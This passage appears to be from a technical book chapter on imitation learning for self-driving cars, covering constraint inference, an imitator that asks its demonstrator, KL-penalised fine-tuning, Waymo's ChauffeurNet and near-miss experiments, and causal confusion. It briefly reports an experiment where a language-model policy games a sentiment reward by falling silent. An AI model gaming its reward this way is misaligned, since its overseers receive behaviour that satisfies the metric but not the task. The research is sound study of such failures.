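Constraint inference uses demonstrations, a reward or a set of features, and usually some knowledge of the dynamics. It doesn't use the cloned policy, so it infers the same constraint for two policies trained on the same demonstrations, even if only one of them waits behind the tractor. The constraint may show that the demonstrations contained enough information to learn the rule, but it doesn't show that either policy learned it.

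Recording the policy's own drives and treating them as the demonstrations does not by itself solve this problem, because the methods assume a demonstrator who would have taken the shortcut if it were allowed. A cloned policy that never learned to overtake also stays behind the tractor, and the algorithm would wrongly infer that it had learned a prohibition. To rule that out, the tester has to show that the policy overtakes where the line is dashed, which is itself a counterfactual test of the policy.

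Constraint inference is more useful for designing such tests because it gives the tester an explicit candidate rule. The tester can then run the policy in situations where the demonstrators passed up a more efficient route, since the rule would limit the policy's choice there.

Engineers can also train a new policy directly under the inferred constraint instead of cloning the drivers, but that policy still needs testing. Liu and colleagues trained policies this way on a simulated highway, using four methods and demonstrations from agents that kept to a speed limit. The resulting policies broke the limit in 14% to 33% of runs, and the method with the lowest rate drove far worse than the others.

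## An imitator that asks its demonstrator when it is unsure

Testers can only sample the situations a policy will meet, so it would be very valuable to prove that an imitator won't do anything its demonstrator wouldn't. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove something close to this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for an imitator that can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. The imitator learns online, so it keeps learning while it acts, and its environment is never reset after a mistake, even in training.

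### When the candidates disagree

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each candidate is a complete policy, with a weight for how likely it is to be the true one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. It doesn't update the weights after its own actions, because those carry no information about the demonstrator.

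It then makes a shortlist. Starting from the heaviest candidate, it keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own. For each action a, it takes the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate π gives:

P(imitator takes a) = min π(a | history)

If the shortlisted candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

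Suppose the imitator has three candidate models of a careful driver. The recordings contain plenty of overtaking on roads with dashed lines, but no slow vehicles on roads with solid lines. All three candidates overtake 90% of the time when the line is dashed. The car then comes up behind a tractor on a road with a solid line, and the opposite lane is empty.

| Candidate | Weight | Waits | Overtakes |
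|---|---|---|---|
| Solid lines forbid overtaking | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| The type of line makes no difference | 0.3 | 10% | 90% |
| Solid lines discourage overtaking | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |

Because the candidates agree on everything in the recordings, more recordings of the same kind would not change their weights. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the candidates by weight, so it would overtake with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 37%. With α = 0.1, the asking imitator shortlists all three candidates. Its probability of overtaking is 0%, of waiting 10% and of asking 90%.

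If the imitator asks and the driver waits, the weights become 0.79, 0.05 and 0.16, and the second candidate drops off the shortlist. At the next tractor, the imitator waits or asks with equal probability. A second answer of "wait" removes the third candidate, and from then on the imitator waits without asking. Two answers in a binding situation are enough to rule out both candidates, which no number of ordinary recordings could do.

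This depends on α being small enough. If the first candidate had started with a weight of 0.05, and the others with 0.6 and 0.35, the first would never have made the shortlist, and the imitator would have crossed the solid line half the time without asking. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's weight, but they have no general method for estimating that weight.

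### What the theorem guarantees

If the true model starts with weight w, it stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the tractor example this bound is only 80%, but lowering α to 0.001 raises it to 99.8%. As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability, so if the demonstrator would never cross a solid line, the imitator won't either. With α at 0.001, the chance that the imitator ever crosses one is therefore at most 0.2%.

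The guarantee is weaker for things the demonstrator does occasionally. If the imitator asks with probability θ at some step, its total probability of taking any given action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over a run. Over 1,000 steps, a bad outcome could be up to 2.7 times as likely as under the demonstrator if θ is 0.1%, and up to about 21,000 times as likely if θ is 1%.

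Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's lifetime is finite, so asking becomes rarer over time. But that expectation averages over all possible outcomes, and the imitator may keep asking for unusually long in the rare cases where something bad happens. Their bound on an unlikely event therefore tightens very slowly as the demonstrator's probability of that event falls, at a rate that depends on the probability's logarithm. For two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the bound drops below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability is less than about 1 in 10^214,000, so it gives no useful limit for a driver who strays over the line once in a million trips.

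The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation, where it learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million candidate models, which included the true model by construction. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,000 requests each, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

The number of questions could be much larger. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post in which Cohen announced the result, a reader described a case where the number grows in proportion to 1/w. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and each false one differs from the truth in only one situation, which no other false candidate gets wrong. Each answer then eliminates only one candidate, so the imitator may need 999 answers. Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this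 bad, but expected that in practice many false candidates would be wrong in the same situations. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten answers would be enough.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train an imitator further to earn a reward, such as progress along a route, and penalize it for moving too far from the original imitator. They hope it will become more capable but still avoid things the demonstrator would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may fail even if the imitator is an excellent predictor.

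The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy π and an imitator β is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

summed over actions and measured in units called nats. The ordinary Bayesian imitator in the tractor example overtakes with probability 37%, so a policy that always overtakes there pays ln(1/0.37), or about 1 nat. Measured against the real driver, who never overtakes there, the penalty would be infinite.

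Making the imitator more accurate reduces the problem but may not remove it. If the imitator breaks a rule with probability 0.1%, its behaviour-cloning loss at that step is only 0.001 nats. Further training can then increase that probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by exp(reward/penalty strength) and rescales.

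 Under this formula, if crossing the line earns an extra reward of 10 times the penalty strength, the 0.1% becomes 96%.

More data may not help either. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised Bayesian imitator whose candidates include every computable policy. Each extra bit of program length halves a candidate's starting weight. Every candidate has a twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues the reward. Both fit the data equally well until that event, so a twin whose program is 20 bits longer keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, however many recordings there are. A policy that switches to pursuing the reward after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats), even if it never switches back.

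As the log grows, the simplest events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that other simple events keep happening for the first time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their experiment used Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time, as both the imitator and a student in a written conversation. They trained a policy to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The policy could move at most 10 or 20 nats away from the imitator over the whole conversation.

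With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the automatic sentiment scorer rated as neutral, so the policy kept receiving a middling reward. The first few silences used much of the budget, but later ones used almost none, because Mixtral gives a high probability to more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

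A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are this silent even once in 22,000 conversations, so they think the policy had moved further from people than from Mixtral, though they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns reward.

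Cohen and colleagues propose measuring closeness to the asking imitator's minimums instead of to the Bayesian average. In the tractor example, the minimum for overtaking is zero, so any finite budget rules it out. The minimum for waiting is only 10%, so even waiting uses 2.3 nats, and a policy with a small budget would have to ask. They couldn't test this because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the asking imitator at that scale.

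Researchers still use closeness penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses imitation learning with a KL penalty whose reference policy can come from behaviour cloning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) keeps the penalty and uses the lowest of several reward estimates. This protects against errors in the reward, but not against an imitator that assigns some probability to forbidden acts.

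### With only a fixed log

A policy trained once on a fixed log can't ask its demonstrator anything, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Ordinary behaviour cloning also produces a single network, with no other candidates whose disagreement could signal a problem. In the tractor example, this is like picking one row of the table without knowing which row it is.

The assumption that the true demonstrator is among the candidates can fail even when the imitator can ask questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that it is unrealistic in many settings, because no computational model matches a person exactly. The failure is harder to notice with a fixed log, because there are no later answers that could contradict every candidate. The log can still be a useful starting point for an imitator that asks questions, but it only helps separate candidates that disagree about something in it.

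Even a demonstrator who is on call has to answer in time. A car at 20 m/s travels 60 metres during a three-second wait. Stopping to wait is also an action, and may be unsafe on a motorway.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use unfamiliarity rather than disagreement between candidates to decide when the agent should ask. Their agent asks a mentor when its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already recommended the action it is considering. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Solid and dashed lines look much alike in camera images, so the similarity measure would have to treat them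 as very different. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, and the paper leaves the use of an existing dataset as a starting point to future work.

If nobody can answer, a system can at least decline to act. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that draws an output from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others give it a similar probability. After a set number of failed tries, the system abstains. With ten tries, the risk of an unsafe output is at most ten times the average risk of the safest models. The user needs to know how many models are safe, but not which ones. The method offers no protection if all the models are unsafe.

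An engineer could train several driving policies on the same log and have the car slow down when they disagree, but the policies might all have learned the same habit. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models answering medical questions. The models' final level of agreement distinguished correct from incorrect consensus answers with a score of 0.512, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

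## Two Waymo experiments on missing near misses

A policy trained on a fixed log gets no further help from its demonstrator, but its developers can add the missing situations. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, tried this in 2018 and 2022 with two simple driving rules, don't hit anything and don't leave the road. Both times they found that copying drivers wasn't enough, even with an enormous number of recordings.

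### Why careful drivers leave few near misses

A near miss is an event that almost became a collision or violation. Suppose a van is partly blocking the lane. A careful driver sees it from 60 metres away and steers gently around it. The rule against hitting things matters much more when a car is ten metres behind the van and still heading straight for it. Careful drivers don't get into that position, so their demonstrations don't show what to do there, but a cloned policy that drifts or reacts late will get into it.

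Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) explains that the company doesn't want drivers to have near-collisions or climb kerbs just to show a network how to recover.

Most driving doesn't involve anybody else. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) looked through a random sample of Waymo's recordings for *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. In about half, the recording car was the only road user in motion. Another quarter contained other moving road users, but not necessarily close enough to affect it. Waymo's public motion dataset is similar. Zöllner (2026) reports in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that the recording car never moves in 20% of the clips, and that 30% of the opening frames have nobody within ten metres.

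For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual scenes. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles (0.1%), and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 2,000 miles. Those miles still include roadworks, animals and odd vehicles that the car passed without difficulty, so near misses must be rarer.

Near-miss recordings exist elsewhere. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) uses a Tokyo dashcam collection of over 220,000 near-accidents, each with about ten seconds of driving before the critical moment. These recordings could be very useful for testing, but a policy that cloned whole clips would also learn how to get into a near-accident.

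The shortage is worse because the right action can change abruptly in these situations. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The turning car can go if the oncoming car slows down, but has to wait if the oncoming car is slightly faster. A learned policy's actions tend to change smoothly between similar situations, so with few examples near the point where the right action changes, the policy might pull halfway out, which is worse than going or waiting.

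### ChauffeurNet, 2018

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. They report 30 million examples in the summary and 26 million in the data section. The network's input is a top-down picture drawn by other software, rather than camera images. The picture covers an area 80 metres square and shows the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and planned route, with a box for each road user. The network outputs ten future positions for the car, 0.2 seconds apart. Because the input is a drawing, the researchers could move the car or delete a stop sign and draw the scene again.

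Plain cloning worked in simple simulated scenes with stop signs, red lights and clear lanes. But when the researchers put a parked car at the roadside, the cloned policy hit it in about half of 20 scenes and sometimes got stuck behind it. When they started the policy's car off-centre before a bend, it never recovered.

Even in this version, Bansal and colleagues included one fix, hiding the network's past motion in half of the training examples. A network that sees its own past motion can learn to rely on it and stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down, like the car at the yellow light in Spencer and colleagues' example.

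The researchers created the missing situations by editing the experts' trajectories. They kept the start and end of a short stretch of driving, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the three points and discarded curves too sharp to drive. In the edited trajectories, the car goes off course and then returns to the expert's path. In some of them it hits other road users or leaves the road, and the researchers deliberately kept those.

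They also added losses for bad outcomes. The collision loss at each predicted moment is

(1/N) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

where the sum runs over all N pixels of the picture, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. Each pixel is 20 cm wide. If the predicted car overlaps a parked one by one metre by two, that is 50 pixels, and with B at 0.8 the sum is 40. If nothing overlaps, it is zero. The on-road loss works the same way, with pixels outside the road in place of other vehicles. A third loss penalises leaving the path the example follows, whatever the speed.

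The experts never hit anything, so once a network predicts their paths well, its predictions no longer overlap anything either. The collision loss is then almost zero on every real recording, and the network learns nothing more from it. The artificial collisions in the edited trajectories keep the loss active throughout training.

The edited examples also cause a conflict, because the imitation loss rewards the network for copying a path into a parked car while the collision loss penalises it. Bansal and colleagues gave these examples a tenth of the usual weight. They also compared two further remedies, halving the weight of the imitation losses everywhere and switching them off for a random half of the examples. The table shows how each version did in 20 scenes of each kind.

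| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered before the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | About half | None |
| Plus edited trajectories | About half | About half |
| Plus losses for bad outcomes | About half | About half |
| Same, imitation at half weight | About half | All |
| Same, imitation off for half the examples | 10% | All |

Edited trajectories alone taught the network to recover from small deviations but not to avoid the parked car. Adding losses didn't teach it to avoid the car either until the researchers stopped training it to copy every example. The best version still collided in two of 20 scenes, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 32%. Some scenes, though, left too little time for any driver to react. In two other scenes, it grazed the edge of the road while trying to get around a slow car.

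Bansal and colleagues then ran a counterfactual test on this best version. They simulated 20 scenes with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without the other vehicles, and the network behaved correctly in all of them. In Waymo's published example, the car stops fully at the sign, but not after the researchers delete it. This is good evidence that the sign causes the stop, although 20 scenes without a failure are too few to show that failures are rare. The researchers report the test only for the final version, so we don't know whether the plain clone, which also stopped at signs, did so because of them. Stopping at a sign is also easier to learn than a prohibition, because drivers demonstrate it thousands of times.

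A tester who used only recordings would have chosen the wrong network. On 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, the plain clone predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version, even though the clone drove far worse in closed loop.

Waymo drove a minivan with the final version on a private test track, but Bansal and colleagues say it wasn't yet fully competitive with existing planners. One fault was that it became too aggressive in rare situations, for example by trying to pass a slow vehicle. That sounds a lot like the tractor problem. If the opposite lane is empty, neither the collision loss nor the on-road loss discourages crossing a solid line, since the opposite lane is also road.

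### Ranking scenes by what another driver would have done

The 2022 experiment relied on a method for finding dangerous scenes in recordings where nothing dangerous happened. Bronstein and colleagues had developed the method from Waymo's ordinary testing, in which engineers replay a recorded drive and let a planner under development control the car. Sometimes the planner collides, or nearly does, where the original driver had no trouble. The researchers labelled those scenes 1 if the planner was at fault, and scenes without such an event 0.

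They then trained a small network to predict the label from two overhead pictures of the recording, one showing the car's path and the other showing everything else. The training set had 5,600 scenes labelled 1 and 80,000 labelled 0. The network's output can rank scenes by how likely a planner is to get into trouble there, but it is not a true probability because the researchers had discarded most of the uneventful scenes. They used several planners, so the ranking doesn't depend on one planner's quirks.

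Bronstein and colleagues used these scores to choose training data for an imitator. Their full set held over 14,000 hours of driving.

| Training data | Test scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% |
| A tenth, shifting gradually towards hard scenes | 1.25% |

Nine-tenths of the recordings did not measurably improve the policy. A policy trained only on hard scenes did no better on easy scenes than one trained on a random tenth of the recordings, and sometimes did worse. The gradual shift gave the lowest overall failure rate.

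### Imitation with a penalty, 2022

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, took over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Their policy π maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the reward R that the policy collects in simulation, discounted by γ. The second is the behaviour-cloning objective from the first section, averaged over the recordings, and λ sets how much imitation matters. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but in situations the drivers never got into, the policy learns mostly from the reward.

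The reward contains only penalties. The policy starts losing reward when it comes within one metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and a gap of 0.4 metres brings a penalty of 0.6 at each step, so near misses are penalised even without contact. A simpler penalty that applied only to collisions and off-road driving worked less well. The policy's own driving during training produces near misses, so nobody has to record them.

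Lu and colleagues compared the combination with plain cloning, with reward alone, and with an imitator called MGAIL. MGAIL learns in closed loop by trying to make its simulated driving indistinguishable from the experts', but it gets no penalty for collisions. They included it because some of the improvement over plain cloning could come from practice in simulation rather than from the reward. The table gives the share of ten-second scenes in which each policy, trained on all the data, collided or drove off the road.

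| Method | All scenes | Hardest 50% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 4.35% | 5.14% | 6.72% | 9.74% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 2.48% | 3.40% | 4.22% | 7.28% |
| Reward alone | 6.66% | 4.12% | 4.64% | 5.29% |
| Imitation and reward | 3.35% | 2.64% | 2.88% | 3.72% |

The first column comes from a different set of recordings than the others, so comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing results across a row.

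All four methods did better on the hardest scenes when trained on the hardest tenth of the data. With that training, plain cloning failed in 5.79% of the hardest 1% of scenes, closed-loop imitation in 4.21% and the combination in 2.59%. The paper's headline result, a 38% reduction in failures, is the drop from 4.21% to 2.59%.

Some of this safety may have come from driving less. With the same training data, the combined policy covered 88% of the experts' distance, compared with 97% for closed-loop imitation. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress recovered a good deal of distance with little loss of safety.

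### What the average hides

A tester who looked only at the first column would choose closed-loop imitation, which fails in 2.48% of all scenes against 3.35% for the combination. But in the hardest 1% of scenes, it fails almost twice as often as the combination, 7.28% against 3.72%. Matching the combination there would lower its overall failure rate by less than 0.04 percentage points, because those scenes are only 1% of the total.

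A bigger random sample doesn't easily solve this. A random sample of 10,000 scenes would include about 100 from the hardest 1%. Closed-loop imitation would fail in about seven of those and the combination in about four, which is too small a difference to tell the two methods apart. Lu and colleagues therefore used about 1,200 scenes, all from the hardest 1%.

The average still matters, since robotaxi passengers mostly ride through ordinary scenes. But some of the simulated failures are less informative than others, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, whereas a real driver would often have braked. Lu and colleagues sorted a small sample of failures from hard scenes. In 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, a replayed vehicle ran into the policy's car, which wasn't where the human driver had been. The same was true of only six of closed-loop imitation's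 40.

The same sample contains a warning for anyone who relies on penalties:

| Kind of failure | Closed-loop imitation | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
| Entered another lane and collided | 0 | 7 |
| A replayed vehicle ran into it | 6 | 15 |

Leaving the road, which the reward penalises, became a much smaller share of the failures. Failures from entering another lane, which the reward doesn't cover, rose from none to seven. The sample is small, and it includes only lane violations that ended in a collision. Still, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy got no explicit reward for obeying traffic rules and had to learn them through imitation, and they attribute a small number of failures to this.

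A penalty for violations adds the rule to training from outside the demonstrations. This is often sensible, as Grislain and colleagues also found with their driver in fog. But a good collision record then shows that the penalty worked, not that the policy could have learned the rule from watching careful people. It also doesn't show whether the policy learned rules that nobody wrote into the reward, so each of those needs its own test.

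### Later work on penalties

In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), Zhang, Tu and colleagues trained simulated highway traffic by combining closed-loop imitation with a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. They used recorded drives and artificial scenes designed by safety engineers. On kinds of dangerous scene that were absent from training, collisions fell from 11.8% with imitation alone to 5.0%. They also note that if the experts never commit infractions, a perfect imitator wouldn't either, so the penalty may leave the ideal policy unchanged, but it helps an imperfect learner get closer to that policy.

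*Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of stating a rule from the effect of practising in situations where the rule matters. The planner assigns probabilities to a set of candidate paths, and a program marks each path as valid or invalid. A path is invalid if, for example, it hits something, leaves the road or runs a red light. The training loss is −ln(P), as in behaviour cloning, but P is the total probability of all the valid paths instead of the probability of the expert's choice, so no expert has to say which valid path is best.

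The planner first learned by imitating a hand-tuned driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. Arasteh and colleagues then ran the planner, collected the scenes where it failed, and applied the new loss to those scenes. Collisions fell from 29.1% of test scenes to 15.7%. With their adaptation of Lu and colleagues' method, the rate was 22.1%. When they applied the new loss only to scenes from the driving program's own drives, the rate was 28.1%, barely changed. Adding a loss for the rule did little until training included scenes where the planner broke it, which is also why ChauffeurNet's collision loss needed artificial collisions.

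Scaling up imitation helps to some extent. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) tested imitation-trained models of increasing size in closed loop, on scenes chosen for interest and variety. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute grew, roughly following a power law that levels off at a constant. This is a reason for caution in generalizing from the 2018 result, which covers one network design and one dataset. But a "failure" could be either a collision or much more or less progress than the human driver made, so the curve doesn't show how far collisions alone would fall.

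Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that a cloned policy's closed-loop results began to level off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. A policy that learned by reinforcement in simulation needed at most 10,000 scenes and had far fewer collisions and off-road events. Waymo still considers imitation insufficient. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that safe deployment takes more than better AI. The company has a commercial reason to say so, since some rivals rely on a single end-to-end model, but the experiments mostly support its position.

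### Searching the logs for the right scenes

Developers now put a lot of effort into finding the few useful scenes already in their data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic", a group of models that searches driving logs for problems and produces feedback for training. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) proposes a risk score for the same purpose. But *RCG* (2025) notes that truly critical interactions remain sparse or absent even in datasets that researchers have mined for risk. Developers can instead generate scenes artificially.

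The difficulty score from 2022 predicts collisions and near misses, so a search that uses it can overlook scenes where a planner might break a traffic rule without causing either. The score would probably rank a tractor on a solid-line road with an empty opposite lane as easy, because a planner that crosses the line there doesn't hit anything. Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding traffic violations to the labels.

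*nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, uses a criterion closer to the idea of a binding situation. A language model with access to the video accepts a clip as valuable only if something unusual clearly changes the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, wait or swerve. This works well for rules that require a visible response, but it can miss prohibitions that people obey by carrying on as before. If a driver goes straight past a forbidden short cut at a steady speed, nothing in the car's behaviour shows that a rule applied.

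Rare scenes also need more careful scoring than ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues point out that a standard test would heavily penalise a car for putting a wheel off the road to avoid an emergency, even though doing so may be reasonable. They had experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments. Their test is still open-loop, but it scores a policy by how closely its plan matches the paths the experts preferred.

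To test a particular rule, it makes more sense to search for situations where that rule constrains the driver. *SMc2f* (2026) develops a search that accepts plain-language descriptions, so a tester could ask for a slow vehicle ahead, a solid centre line and a clear opposite lane. The recordings it finds will show drivers waiting behind the slow vehicle. The tester can then start the policy from the same position in simulation and see whether it waits too.

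## The brake-light experiment

A policy that waits behind the tractor may be responding to the solid line, or to something else that usually accompanies solid lines. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that an imitator can predict its demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still respond to the wrong thing.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" introduces the problem with a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy cloned from the recordings learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. If engineers cover the dashboard and retrain the same network, it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well. The car is only an illustration, and the paper's experiments used simpler tasks.

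An example with made-up numbers shows why recordings don't expose the fault. Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second ago. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on makes two mistakes a minute, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops. It matches the driver on 598 of 600 decisions, or 99.7%. A policy that brakes for pedestrians, but starts half a second earlier than the driver, would match on only 595. A tester who compared the two on new recordings would choose the one that follows the light. On the road, that policy would never brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

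### Why the light predicts braking

What happened a moment ago affects everything the camera sees now, including where the pedestrians are and whether the light is on. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder. The pedestrians affect what the driver does next. The light doesn't, but it still predicts the driver's next action because drivers who are braking usually keep braking, as with the car at the yellow light. Once the policy is driving, its own earlier actions control the light, so the light no longer provides any information about what a good driver would do.

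An experimenter could find out whether the light causes the driver to brake by wiring it to a switch and turning it on and off at random. The driver's braking wouldn't change. Setting the light this way is an intervention. The notation p(A | do(X)) means the probability of action A when somebody sets X to a chosen value instead of just observing it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that matches the driver's responses to all such interventions must have identified which inputs cause the driver's actions.

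### Five tasks with the previous action on display

The experiments used five standard tasks, with the demonstrator's previous action added to the imitator's input. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. The comparison policies had identical networks and the same demonstrations, but without this extra information.

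All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score. Those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 study by Wang and others that show the same pattern for driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's past path predicted better than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it averaged more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

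Statistics computed from the recordings alone didn't identify the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. In MountainCar, the imitator sees the car's position, its speed and the previous action, but only position and speed affect what the demonstrator does. The researchers measured how much information each input gives about the demonstrator's next action, first by itself and then after accounting for the previous moment.

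| Input | By itself | Given the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

When each variable is tested alone, the previous action looks more important than one of the true causes. When the tests control for the previous moment, the current position, current speed and previous action all look irrelevant, because the previous position, speed and action already determine the current position and speed exactly. A standard algorithm for finding causes would therefore find that nothing in the scene affects the demonstrator.

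### Finding the cause by intervening

The proposed remedy starts by training one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden. The network also receives a record of which inputs are hidden, so with n inputs it can act as 2ⁿ policies. One of these policies uses the pedestrians but not the brake light. The researchers used two methods to find that policy.

One way to choose among the policies is to run them. The algorithm picks a subset of inputs, runs the policy that uses that subset for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then uses linear regression to estimate how much each input contributes to the reward, and tries promising subsets more often. The other way is to ask the demonstrator. The algorithm looks for situations where the policies disagree most, asks what the demonstrator would do there, and favours the subsets whose policies predict the answers.

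Both methods identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. Running the policies took tens of episodes, while an adversarial imitation method needed about 1,500 to do as well on Hopper. Asking the demonstrator took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. Randomly hiding inputs without the search helped in both tasks, but much less. Waymo did something similar with past motion in ChauffeurNet.

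The Atari games were harder because the inputs are pixels. The researchers compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, each meant to describe a separate feature of the scene. Even 30 numbers allow about a billion subsets. Running the policies improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it fully offset the harm from showing the previous action. Asking the demonstrator didn't work in any of them. The approach also depends on keeping the features separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with the first method and from −140 to −165 with the second.

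Searching by reward could favour policies that break a prohibition. If the reward is progress towards the destination, a policy that can't see the solid line will overtake the tractor and score higher, so the search will end up hiding the line unless the reward already includes the rule. Asking a careful driver avoids this problem but, like DAgger, helps only if the policies reach situations where breaking the rule would get them to the destination faster.

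In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither a reward nor answers from the demonstrator, only control over how each demonstration starts. If a drive starts at a random distance from a pedestrian, that distance affects both what the camera sees and whether the driver soon brakes. It doesn't affect the brake light at the first moment, because nobody has braked yet. Their algorithm hides inputs that, like the brake light, fail this kind of test. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a true cause, though it may leave some irrelevant inputs visible. They demonstrate it on two small control tasks. For the solid line, the equivalent would be to start drivers behind a tractor on roads with randomly chosen markings.

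All of this assumes the recordings contain the true cause. But a driver may brake after hearing a horn that the cameras can't pick up. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, note that when such causes are hidden, it is generally impossible to work out the demonstrator's policy without further assumptions.

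### Cars that stay stopped

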